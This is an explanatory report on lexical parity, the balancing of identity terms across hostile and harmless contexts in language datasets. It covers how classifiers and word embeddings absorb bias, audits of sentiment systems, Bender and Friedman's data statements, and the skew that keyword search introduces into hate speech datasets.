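# Lexical parity in language datasets: identity terms in positive and negative contexts

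## What lexical parity means

Lexical parity is the idea that a word naming a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf", should appear in a language dataset in favourable or harmless contexts as well as hostile ones. Programs that process language learn from large collections of text. If almost every sentence containing "gay" in such a collection is an insult, a program can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hostility, and may then flag a sentence in which someone simply mentions being gay. This report uses "lexical parity" as a label for the idea, and a later section examines whom to credit with it.

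People who try to balance a dataset can mean at least four different things by "both kinds of context," and a dataset can meet one of these definitions but not another. Understanding why requires some background on how the programs learn.

### How programs learn from text

A text classifier sorts texts into categories. To build one, people collect example texts and label them by hand, for example as toxic or harmless. A learning algorithm then finds which features of the text go with which label. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it could drive people out of a discussion.

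*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces text classification with naive Bayes, one of the simplest algorithms. It ignores word order and records only what share of the training texts carries each label and how frequent each word is in the texts under that label. To score a new text, it multiplies each label's share by the frequencies of all the text's words under that label, then picks the label with the larger product. So a word that is ten times as frequent in toxic texts as in harmless ones multiplies the odds of "toxic" by ten, whether it appears in a wedding announcement or a threat.

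Neural networks can do better because they can take neighbouring words into account. But training adjusts a network's weights according to how far off its predicted labels are. If the training data contain too few harmless sentences with the word "deaf", the crude rule "deaf means toxic" rarely produces an error, so training does little to replace it with a more precise one. Dixon and colleagues describe this as a missing "error signal".

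A label's base rate is the share of all examples that carry it. The base rate for toxicity is usually low. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that 7.99% of about two million comments from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017, are toxic. The rate depends heavily on how dataset builders collect the text. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets. Because these posts are rare, dataset builders often search for keywords or topics that attract abuse, which raises the base rate and can also associate particular words with the toxic label.

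A toxicity classifier produces a false positive when it marks a harmless text as toxic, and a false negative when it lets a toxic text through. Jurafsky and Martin point to studies in which widely used classifiers flagged harmless sentences for merely mentioning women, blind people or gay people. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such errors. If 8% of texts are toxic, a classifier that calls everything harmless is right 92% of the time. A classifier that flags every harmless mention of deaf people loses almost no accuracy, because such sentences are rare.

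A language model learns without labels. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. This association comes from which words occur together, but it can still affect the labels a model later assigns, because people also use language models as classifiers. To classify a sentence's sentiment, they ask the model for it and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

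An identity term is a word or phrase that names a social group, such as one defined by religion, ethnic origin, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Dixon and colleagues listed 51 by hand, while Klu and Sethi (2023) compiled 15,123 in *TIDE*. Klu and Sethi's work shows that any list is rough, because some terms have other meanings ("black" is also a colour) and terms that can refer to the same people may have very different connotations ("undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens"). Garg and colleagues also use "identity terms" for slurs, but lexical parity concerns only the ordinary names. Hostility is part of a slur's meaning, so there would be little point in balancing its contexts.

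### Four versions

Write t for an identity term and P(toxic | t) for the share of toxic texts among the texts that contain t. The four versions are:

- (a) Base-rate parity: P(toxic | t) = P(toxic). Texts containing the term are toxic as often as texts in the dataset as a whole.
- (b) Cross-term parity: P(toxic | t) is the same for every identity term, whatever the base rate.
- (c) Sentiment parity: in unlabelled text, the words surrounding each term are about equally favourable or hostile.
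- (d) Minimal parity: each term appears at least sometimes in a hostile context and at least sometimes in a harmless one.

Base-rate parity for every term entails cross-term parity, because all the shares equal the same number. It also entails minimal parity, as long as the dataset contains both labels. The reverse doesn't hold. If every identity term appeared only in toxic sentences, every share would be 100%, so the dataset would have cross-term parity but not even minimal parity. Unlike the other kinds, sentiment parity doesn't depend on labels.

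*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter condition than base-rate parity. It argues that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, each label must then have a probability of one half given any word in the vocabulary, including "amazing" in film reviews. Base-rate parity applies only to identity terms and uses whatever base rate the dataset has. It holds exactly when the pointwise mutual information between a term t and the toxic label, a standard measure of association equal to log [P(toxic | t) / P(toxic)], is zero.

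A real objection to lexical parity is that if people on some website do attack Muslims more often than they attack other groups, the word "Muslim" is evidence of toxicity there, and a classifier that uses it will score better on text from the same site. Gardner and colleagues concede the equivalent point about "amazing". Using the word helps if the aim is to classify reviews accurately, but misleads if the aim is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. With identity terms, the shortcut also hurts people who use them in harmless sentences. That seems a good reason to want parity even where the raw correlation is genuine, but it rests on a judgement about which errors matter, which can't be made by counting words.

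### A dataset of 1,000 sentences

The table illustrates the differences with an invented dataset of 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are toxic (a base rate of 10%). No sentence contains more than one of the three identity terms. The last column gives the average sentiment of the words around each term, scored −1 for hostile or grim, 0 for neutral and +1 for warm.

| Sentences containing | Number | Toxic | Share toxic | Average sentiment |
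|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| "Muslim" | 10 | 5 | 50% | −1 |
| "deaf" | 10 | 5 | 50% | −0.5 |
| none of these | 960 | 80 | 8.3% | not scored |
| all sentences | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | not scored |

Each term appears in equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences, and the dataset satisfies cross-term parity and minimal parity. It fails base-rate parity because a sentence with one of these terms is five times as likely to be toxic as the average sentence.

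A Naive Bayes classifier trained on 100 toxic and 900 harmless sentences of equal length starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a sentence is toxic. If "deaf" occurs in 5 sentences of each kind, it is nine times as frequent among the toxic ones, so its presence raises the odds to even. The classifier therefore gives "My deaf neighbour plays chess" a toxicity score of 50% if the other words are neutral. The same goes for "gay" and "Muslim", so the classifier treats the three groups alike but worse than everyone else.

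Real comments show a milder version of this. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) reports that in Civil Comments data, 9.6% of comments about men and 9.1% of comments about women were toxic, compared with roughly 8% overall. The rates for the two groups are nearly equal, and both are above the overall rate. The gap is wider for identities in general. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) reports that 14.9% of comments referring to any identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest.

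Adding 100 harmless sentences with "gay", 50 with "Muslim" and 50 with "deaf" brings the invented dataset to parity. Each addition also lowers the toxic share of the whole dataset, which is the share each term has to match. The final dataset has 1,200 sentences, 100 of them toxic, and the toxic share is 8.3% both overall and for each of the three terms. "Deaf" now occurs in 5% of toxic sentences and 5% of harmless ones, so in naive Bayes the word multiplies the odds of toxicity by one, which leaves them unchanged.

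For the last column, suppose the harmless "gay" sentences are about weddings and friends, the harmless "deaf" sentences are neutral notices about captioning, and the harmless "Muslim" sentences are news reports of bombings and arrests, which nobody would label toxic. If the 200 added sentences resemble the existing harmless ones, the average for "gay" rises from 0 to about +0.8, while the average for "Muslim" stays at −1. The repaired dataset then satisfies base-rate parity exactly but is further from sentiment parity than before. A toxicity classifier trained on the labels should not learn to penalise "Muslim", but a language model trained on the same sentences without labels would learn to associate the word with violence.

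*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both kinds of gap. The label gap is the largest difference between any two groups' average labels. It is zero in the invented dataset, both before and after the repair. The paper calls this quantity annotation bias, meaning that annotators judge equivalent content differently depending on the group. However, the formula alone can't distinguish biased annotators from sentences that really differ in hostility.

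One measure for unlabelled text is based on how often a group word g and a trait word w appear within a few words of each other. It is log [P(g, w) / (P(g) P(w))], which is zero when the two words appear together as often as chance predicts. Another measure compares the average sentiment or toxicity scores of texts between groups. A difference in these averages may come from the scoring tool rather than the text. A tool that has learned to treat "Muslim" as negative would score friendly sentences as hostile, so it makes sense to hide the identity term and score only the words around it.

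Exact parity is also unrealistic for rare words. A term that occurs in five sentences can have a toxic share of 0% or 20%, but not 10%. With ten sentences and a base rate of 10%, chance alone would produce two or more toxic sentences about one time in four, but five or more, as with "deaf" above, only about once in 600. Gardner and colleagues propose a statistical test that weighs how far a word's share is from the expected one against how often the word occurs. They also show that collecting more data from the same skewed source doesn't remove the skew. If a word occurs equally often with two labels and a collector discards half the examples that pair it with one of them, the other label will account for two thirds of the remaining examples, regardless of the dataset's size.

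### Data, outputs and authors

All four versions describe a dataset, but a model's fairness depends on its outputs, which researchers usually assess by comparing errors across groups. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, look for systematic differences in a model's performance between demographic groups. For example, a model might wrongly flag harmless sentences about deaf people more often than harmless sentences about Canadians. Parity in the data should help reduce such differences, but it doesn't guarantee that they will disappear. Jurafsky and Martin trace such errors to other causes as well, including biased labellers and components already trained on other text, and balancing the training sentences fixes neither. When Klu and Sethi balanced toxicity rates across groups more thoroughly, their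 classifier performed more evenly across groups but somewhat worse overall.

Whether a model's biased output leads to unfair outcomes depends on how the output is used. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives high toxicity scores to any comment containing "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, this puts people who want to discuss gay life at a disadvantage. If moderators instead use the scores to decide which comments to review first, those comments may appear sooner and other people's comments later. If the site reviews comments in groups but publishes them all at once, the bias may make no difference to anyone.

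In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) use the term "explicit bias" only for skewed results on texts that contain identity terms, and distinguish it from bias that depends on who wrote the text. Lexical parity addresses only explicit bias, partly because dataset builders seldom know who wrote a comment. A dataset could use "deaf" only in harmless contexts without including any sentences by deaf people. A classifier can also penalise a group when the text contains no identity terms. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which toxicity classifiers flagged harmless sentences because they had features of African American English.

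## Restaurant reviews and the word "Mexican"

A program can learn to score a text lower for containing a word even if nobody labelled an example containing that word. Robyn Speer, a developer of ConceptNet, a database of how words and concepts relate, found this while building a program to estimate from reviews how much people liked restaurants. The program ranked Mexican restaurants lower than others, although customers liked the food. In *ConceptNet Numberbatch 17.04* (2017), a post on the project's blog, Speer reported that neither the star ratings nor the text of the reviews explained the difference.

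The post gives no figures for the restaurants, so it is little more than an anecdote, but it is widely cited. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) uses it as an example of bias absorbed from training text. Three months after the post, Speer published a complete program with the same flaw in a tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying* (2017).

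### Building the classifier

The program starts from a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, learned from the words near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Queen", for example, appears in much the same contexts as "king", but more often near "she" and "her". Speer downloaded a ready-made embedding called GloVe, which has 300 numbers for each of 1.9 million words and was trained on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

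Speer then took a published list of positive and negative English words and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart by their vectors. It was right 95% of the time on the tenth of the words held back for testing. The classifier can also score words in the embedding that aren't on the list. A word's score is log [P(positive) / P(negative)], so zero means that positive and negative are equally likely. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores.

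| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "this example is pretty cool" | 3.89 |
| "this example is okay" | 2.80 |
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 2.04 |
| "Let's go get Chinese food" | 1.41 |
| "Let's go get Mexican food" | 0.39 |
| "meh, this example sucks" | −1.18 |

The three sentences about food express the same attitude, yet the Mexican one scored 1.65 lower than the Italian one. First names had a similar effect. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, while "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47.

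The two words differ by more than the sentence scores do, because each sentence score is an average. The program splits the food sentence into six pieces (it cuts "Let's" in two), so "Mexican" must have scored about 9.9 points below "Italian". For comparison, "easygoing" scored 8.7 and "unpopular" −7.9. In a hundred-word review, replacing one "Italian" with "Mexican" would lower the average by only 0.1, but that can be enough to change a restaurant's place in a ranking, and reviewers often name the cuisine more than once.

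### How web text lowers the score of a good review

Nobody had labeled "Mexican" as negative for the classifier. Speer's explanation is that web pages often use "Mexican" together with "illegal", especially when discussing immigration, so the embedding gives the two words similar vectors. Because "illegal" is negative, the classifier gives "Mexican" a low score too. Speer didn't test this explanation by removing the immigration text and training a new embedding, but it fits how embeddings work.

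An invented embedding with two numbers per word illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that, out of every ten occurrences of a word, the "pleasure count" is the number with a word about food or enjoyment nearby, and the "trouble count" is the number with a word about crime or quarrels nearby. (The numbers in a real embedding have no such readable meaning.)

| Word | Pleasure count | Trouble count | On the labelled list? | Score |
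|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 4 | 0 | yes, positive | 4 |
| friendly | 2 | 0 | yes, positive | 2 |
| illegal | 0 | 4 | yes, negative | −4 |
| rude | 0 | 2 | yes, negative | −2 |
| staff | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| food | 3 | 1 | no | 2 |
| Italian | 3 | 1 | no | 2 |
| Mexican | 3 | 5 | no | −2 |

The classifier is trained on only the four labelled words. Because these are symmetrical, it learns to score a word by subtracting its trouble count from its pleasure count (up to a scaling factor), and it applies the same rule to every other word. "Friendly staff, delicious Italian food" then averages (2 + 0 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 2.0. Changing "Italian" to "Mexican" lowers the average to 1.2, as does changing "Friendly" to "Rude".

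Balancing the labelled data wouldn't help, because "Mexican" doesn't occur in it. Speer tried adding 800 neutral words to the training list, with little effect on the results. The web text behind the embedding lacks sentiment parity. If "Mexican" had a trouble count of 1, like "Italian", the two reviews would tie. But someone who could only add harmless text would need four new occurrences of "Mexican" for every existing one to bring the count from 5 down to 1, which is an enormous amount of writing for a word so common in a web crawl.

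### Correcting the vectors

Speer instead changed the vectors after training, with a method that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had published in 2016 for gender stereotypes. The method finds a direction in the embedding that separates words such as "he" and "she". If g is the unit vector in that direction, the method replaces the vector w of a word such as "programmer" with w − (w · g)g, which has no component along g. Words whose meaning includes gender, such as "mother", keep their component along g. For ethnicity and religion, Speer had no agreed list of associations to remove, and so aimed to remove the correlation between words for groups and words expressing positive or negative sentiment.

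The corrected embedding, ConceptNet Numberbatch, showed less bias on a test with 153 first names in four groups: typically white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. Speer measured bias by the F-value, which compares how much sentiment scores vary between the groups with how much they vary within them. It was 13.0 for GloVe, 15.6 for word2vec (an older embedding made from Google News articles) and 3.8 for Numberbatch. If the groups didn't differ at all, a value of 3.8 or more would turn up only about 1% of the time, so some bias almost certainly remained. Speer acknowledged this, and didn't report new scores for the food sentences.

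Accuracy on the positive and negative words rose from 95.0% with GloVe to 97.5% with Numberbatch, and Speer concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The experiment does not establish this, because Numberbatch combines GloVe and word2vec with ConceptNet's own database, and the extra data may explain the gain. When Speer measured the correction separately, on word-similarity tests, it lowered performance by about 1%. The correction has been a standard step in building Numberbatch ever since, according to Speer, Chin and colleagues in *ConceptNet Numberbatch*.

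A more serious concern is that such corrections may hide an association from one measure without removing it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined Bolukbasi's corrected embedding and another that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained to collect gender information in a single number, which users could then discard. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before correction, excluding words like "mother", and used a program with no access to gender labels to sort the corrected vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original associations 92.5% of the time for Bolukbasi's embedding and 85.6% for Zhao's. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9% for Bolukbasi's embedding and 96.5% for Zhao's, compared with 50% for guessing.

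This happens because the correction changes how a word relates to "he" and "she" but hardly changes how it relates to other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg worry that a résumé-sorting program could learn from such neighbours to prefer men without using any explicitly gendered word.

The same thing could happen with "Mexican". Suppose the invented embedding had a third number, counting nearby words about borders and visas, which was high for "illegal" and "Mexican" and low for "Italian". Setting every trouble count to zero would make "Mexican" and "Italian" look alike on the two original numbers. But a classifier trained on the corrected vectors could still learn from "illegal" that a high border count is negative, and score "Mexican" lower as a result. Gonen and Goldberg studied only gender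 and didn't test Numberbatch, so it is unknown how much of this applies to Speer's correction. Speer did retrain the classifier after the correction, and still found bias, though less than before.

### Testing 219 sentiment systems

Some readers of the tutorial objected that nobody doing serious work builds classifiers this way. Speer replied in *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) with scores from Perspective, a toxicity classifier made by an offshoot of Google. Perspective rated "Let's go get Italian food" 9% likely to be toxic, and the same sentence with "Mexican" 29%. Speer had assumed that Perspective was built on word2vec, but withdrew that claim after hearing from its developers. The scores therefore show a similar bias in a real product, but they don't show that it came from an embedding.

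Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) provided much broader evidence in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They helped run a competition in which 50 teams submitted 219 systems for rating tweets from 0 to 1. Some systems rated how positive the writer's state of mind was, and others rated the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. The organizers gave the teams a second set of texts to score, without saying what it was for. It contained 8,640 sentences built from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The [person] slot held either a phrase like "my mom" or "my dad", or one of 40 first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans.

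For each system, the researchers compared scores for sentences that differed only in the person mentioned. They counted a system as biased if the difference in scores between genders or races was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. By that standard, 167 of the 219 systems (76%) showed gender bias and 186 (85%) showed racial bias. Of the 36 systems that rated positivity, 29 gave higher scores to sentences with European American names and four to sentences with African American names. Most systems that rated anger, fear or sadness gave higher scores to sentences with African American names.

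The gaps were mostly small. In systems with a significant gap, the average difference was at most 0.03, and for race and positivity it was nearer 0.01. The largest difference for any one pair of sentences was 0.34. Race gaps were more common but smaller than gender gaps, perhaps partly because each race comparison averages over 20 names on each side, which smooths out oddities of individual names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether such small gaps matter in practice. A gap of 0.01 would hardly affect the reading of one tweet, but it could affect a ranking of thousands of people with similar scores. Most of the systems without significant gaps did badly at the main task of rating tweets, so bias was not a sign of a poorly built system.

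The study couldn't establish where the bias came from, because the teams had used many different embeddings, word lists and training texts. The organizers' baseline system offers one clue. It learned only from which words occurred in the labelled tweets, with no embedding or other outside resource. Its race gaps varied by less than 0.002, and for everything except joy they ran in the opposite direction to those of most competitors. This suggests that much of the race bias came from the outside resources, as in Speer's program, though the systems also differed in other ways. The baseline showed somewhat larger gender gaps, so the labelled tweets weren't neutral either.

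### Sentiment models in 2025 and 2026

Few people would build a sentiment classifier from GloVe vectors today, but newer models still show such gaps. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) tested 14 sentiment models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, choosing them by number of downloads. They counted a failure whenever changing the group mentioned in a sentence moved a model's score by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. With Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences, the models failed 4.7% of the gender tests and 7.2% of the race tests. With more varied sentences written by a language model, they failed 14.4% of the tests for nationality, 17.0% for religion and 20.5% for disability.

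There are two reasons to be cautious about the higher rates. A test in the new set contains about four versions of a sentence on average, and a large gap between any two counts as a failure, so there are more chances to fail than with a single pair. The language model also sometimes changed more than the group, for example by swapping one dish or sport for another. The researchers removed over 2,000 faulty tests, but they probably missed some.

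Many people now use general-purpose language models to judge sentiment. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) tested several small models on Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences and found gaps that depended heavily on the wording. The smallest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, gave sentences containing "displeasing" an average intensity of 67 when they were about men and 43 when they were about women. For sentences containing "enraged", both averages were about 59.

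The study closest to Speer's example is *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026). It gave 16 language models sentences whose wording determined the right answer, changing only the country. For instance, if a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for proof, the correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. Across four tasks, including sentiment analysis, Western countries averaged 0.28 standard deviations above the mean for all countries, while countries of the Global South averaged 0.05 below it. These figures show that the models consistently favoured some countries, but not how far their probabilities moved or how often they answered wrongly. Bias was weaker in models trained to follow instructions and stronger in larger models. The audit covered only models with public weights, such as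 Llama and Qwen, because testing closed models on the same scale would have cost too much.

Some evidence suggests that gaps linked to people's names have shrunk, though it comes from a different kind of scoring task. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave average scores of 7.54 with Anglo names, 7.61 with Latino names and 7.63 with Arabic names, differences small enough to be due to chance. But changing the country of origin moved the average by a statistically significant 0.13.

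## What Bender and her co-authors recommended

Speer traced the low scores of Mexican restaurants to the text the word vectors came from. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her co-authors want dataset builders to routinely publish where their text comes from. They have also warned that careless filtering of web text removes favourable descriptions of marginalized groups. Both points bear on lexical parity, but Bender's papers of 2018 and 2021, and an article, a guide and a set of lecture slides from 2024, contain neither the phrase nor any rule for balancing the contexts of an identity term. The numerical rule comes from others, chiefly Dixon and colleagues, who published it a year before Bender's first paper on documenting datasets.

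### Data statements

Bender and Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement, a structured description of why its builders collected it, whose language it contains, who labelled it and in what setting. They borrowed the idea from psychology and medicine, where researchers describe the people they studied so that readers can judge whether a finding applies to other people.

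Bender and Friedman call a system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. Pre-existing bias comes from society, and a program learns it from what people write. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting it wasn't built for. Bender and Friedman imagine a hospital in the American Midwest that detects outbreaks of disease from tweets and shares its program with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria. The program fails there because one component, trained on edited American and British text, discards many Nigerian tweets as "not English". With a data statement for that component, the staff in Abuja could have spotted the mismatch before they relied on the program.

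Bender and Friedman hold that language data will always contain pre-existing bias, and that nobody can build a system immune to emergent bias. If no dataset can be free of bias, the next best thing is to tell users what is in it. Someone who writes a data statement warns users about the skew but leaves it in place, whereas someone who balances a dataset for lexical parity treats the skew as a defect to repair before training.

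They use the "Mexican" example to show how such information helps with diagnosis. In their account, explaining the result depended on knowing that the vectors came from general web text and what prejudices such text tends to contain. That seems right but incomplete, because Speer first had to notice the odd rankings and then guess that "illegal" was to blame. A data statement for the vectors would have recorded that they came from web pages, but not how often "Mexican" appears near "illegal", and the same description would fit any other web crawl. So the documentation narrows the search for a cause once somebody has noticed a problem, but it doesn't identify the word responsible.

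Bender and Friedman write that data statements "do not in and of themselves solve the entire problem of bias". They compare data statements to accessible technology in the workplace. Designers can make sure that disabled people are able to use the equipment, but an employer still has to hire them. In the lecture slides *Societal Impacts of Language Technology*, Bender (2024) calls data statements "not a panacea" and names problems they probably won't address, such as virtual assistants with female personas. She also returns to the restaurant example from the side of the owner, who loses customers because of a program that he or she never chose and may never have heard of.

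### Hate speech tweets found by keyword

Bender and Friedman wrote data statements for two existing datasets to show that it could be done. One dataset holds interviews with staff of the international criminal tribunal for Rwanda. The other grew out of Waseem and Hovy's work in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016) and holds about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. The table summarizes what Bender and Friedman entered for the tweets under each of the nine elements of the original schema.

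| Element | What it asks for | Entry for the tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts, and why these | Results of searches for contentious terms and topics, plus the timelines of some prolific users of those terms |
| Language variety | A standard language code and a description in prose | English, including at least Australian and US varieties |
| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, class, number of speakers, disordered speech | More than 1,500 accounts; probably mostly white; gender unknown |
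| Annotator demographic | Much the same for the people who labelled the data, plus their training | 1,065 crowdworkers, and 16 experts versed in feminism, most of them native speakers of Danish |
| Speech situation | Time, place, medium, spontaneity, intended audience | Informal tweets from April 2013 to December 2015, about 23% of them reactions to one television show |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Racist tweets mostly about Islam; sexist tweets mostly about the show, or from people denying that they are sexist |
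| Recording quality | Equipment and noise | Not applicable |
| Other | Anything else of relevance | Nothing |
| Provenance appendix | Data statements for any source datasets | Not applicable |

The first row matters most for lexical parity. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms, including "immigrant", "islam terrorism", "arab terror", "feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism" and "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest whose female contestants attracted sexist abuse. According to the data statement, the search terms came partly from members of feminist Facebook groups. Waseem and Hovy didn't report this in their original paper, and Bender and Friedman learned it by talking to Waseem two years later, which is a good reason to record such details when a dataset is made.

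Waseem and Hovy had a practical reason to search by keyword. Of the 16,914 tweets they labelled, 1,972 were racist and 3,383 were sexist, so about 32% were hateful. At most about 3% of a random sample would be hateful, so they would have had to label roughly 180,000 tweets to find as many.

### How a search makes contexts one-sided

A search changes how strongly a word goes with hostility, because it doesn't catch hateful and harmless uses of the word at the same rate. For tweets containing an identity term t,

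odds of hateful in the dataset = odds of hateful on Twitter × P(collected | hateful, t) / P(collected | harmless, t).

Suppose that 1,000 tweets contain the word "Islam" and that 20 of them are hateful. A search for "islam terrorism" might return 10 of the hateful tweets but only 10 of the 980 harmless ones, since holiday greetings and questions about prayer times rarely mention terrorism. The hateful share of tweets containing "Islam" would then rise from 2% on Twitter to 50% in the dataset. A classifier trained on that dataset will learn that "Islam" is a strong sign of hate, even if every label is correct and the annotators are free of prejudice.

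Waseem and Hovy believed that their method guarded against this. Their search also caught harmless tweets with the same words, such as one arguing that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing. So the dataset has minimal parity for "Muslims", in that the word appears in both kinds of tweet. But a harmless tweet found by searching for contentious terms is likely to be part of a quarrel about terrorism or immigration, so the dataset contains few everyday mentions of Muslims.

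The result is visible in Waseem and Hovy's own classifier, which used sequences of up to four characters. The sequences that most strongly indicated racism included "isla", "slam", "musl" and "slim", all fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim". None of the top indicators came from a slur. Waseem and Hovy note that the most frequent words in the racist tweets are ones people need in order to discuss Islam at all. They don't count the harmless tweets containing "Islam", so readers can't work out from their paper what share of the tweets containing the word are toxic.

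Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, measured how this kind of skew affects a classifier. They trained one on the Waseem and Hovy data and tested it on 500 randomly chosen tweets containing "football" or "sport". It marked 70% of them as abusive, but after reading the tweets, the researchers judged that at most 5% were, which makes at least 325 false positives. The cause was a large batch of training tweets about whether women should commentate on football, many of them sexist. The words most closely associated with abuse in the dataset included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a dataset closer to a random sample of Twitter, these words were nearly all swear words, slurs and insults.

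They had become suspicious because the scores on this dataset were too high. Abuse without abusive words, such as sarcasm or stereotyping, is harder to detect, so datasets with a lot of it usually produce low scores. In the Waseem and Hovy data, only 44% of the abusive tweets contained a word from a list of abusive words. Yet the classifier reached an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100, compared with 71.8 on a dataset where 51% of the abusive posts contained such a word. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are abusive with the share of abusive texts that are flagged.

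Deleting 25 topic words with no real connection to abuse, such as "football", lowered the score to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms lowered it to 76.3. When Wiegand and colleagues tested the classifier on five other datasets, it scored between 53.0 and 61.7. Some of that drop is normal, since every classifier did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on, but two classifiers trained on less selective samples still scored about 85 on each other's data.

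Most of the racist and sexist tweets also come from very few people. According to Wiegand and colleagues, one account wrote about 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can therefore do well by learning one person's habits. Bender and Friedman's data statement doesn't reveal this. Its entry for speakers gives the kind of figure the schema calls for, more than 1,500 accounts, which suggests a wide range of voices. The original paper was more informative, reporting that only nine users had written all the racist tweets. Lexical parity wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Someone could add harmless tweets with the word "Islam" until the shares matched, and the racist tweets would still come almost entirely from one person.

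### The cost of repairing a skewed sample

Wiegand and colleagues found a more extreme case for an identity term in a dataset that William Warner and Julia Hirschberg published in 2012. Almost 80% of its 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of its posts are abusive. In another dataset, made from Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse, common Arabic first names such as Nahid were strong signs of abuse.

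As a remedy, Wiegand and colleagues suggest sampling more posts that contain the skewed word. Random posts about football are rarely sexist, so adding them weakens the association between the word and sexism. The researchers credit this method to Dixon and colleagues and to an earlier paper of their own, not to Bender.

Balancing even one word can take a lot of work. If each mention of "Jew" in the 2012 dataset is in a separate post, about 205 of 256 such posts are abusive. To bring the word down to the dataset's overall rate of abuse, its builders would have to add about 2,000 harmless posts containing "Jew" to a dataset of only 3,438 posts. They would also have to read every candidate post, because some would be abusive. Wiegand and colleagues warn that the Waseem and Hovy data contain many more skewed words than the few they name, so adding posts for only a handful of words wouldn't balance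 the dataset.

It may take less work to avoid keywords in the first place. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, began with a large random sample of tweets. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older datasets, kept every tweet that any of these models scored above a threshold, and drew tweets at random from that pool for people to label. About 14% were hateful, which is less than half the share in the Waseem and Hovy data but several times the natural rate. The tweets also covered a wider range of hate than earlier datasets had.

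One of the five older datasets was Waseem and Hovy's, so its skew probably affected which tweets entered the pool. The skew could even help, because a model that wrongly flags every mention of Islam will add harmless mentions to the pool. Once people label these as harmless, they become the counterexamples that the older dataset lacked. This is a guess about how the method should behave, and any benefit depends on how many harmless mentions clear the threshold.

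### Favourable text and what filters remove

Bender came closest to lexical parity in 2021, in a paper about language models rather than labelled datasets. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, dispute the assumption that a large enough collection of web text must represent everyone. They follow the text from the writer to the finished dataset and argue that marginalized people lose ground at every step:

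- Access: young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet. Among American users of Reddit, a discussion site whose links determined what went into the training data for GPT-2, 67% were men in 2016.
- Staying: harassment drives people away. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up.
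- Crawling: programs that collect web pages find well-linked sites more easily. Some older people blog about age discrimination, but few other sites link to their blogs.
- Filtering: dataset builders then discard pages that look like junk or contain forbidden words.

Their main example of filtering is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web text from which Google removed every page containing any of about 400 words. Most of the words on the list concern sex, and a few are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list includes "twink", a word gay men use for a slim, young-looking man, so the filter can remove a forum where gay men talk among themselves because of one ordinary word. Bender and colleagues conclude that filtering out what marginalized people write removes text that reclaims slurs and "describes marginalized identities in a positive light".

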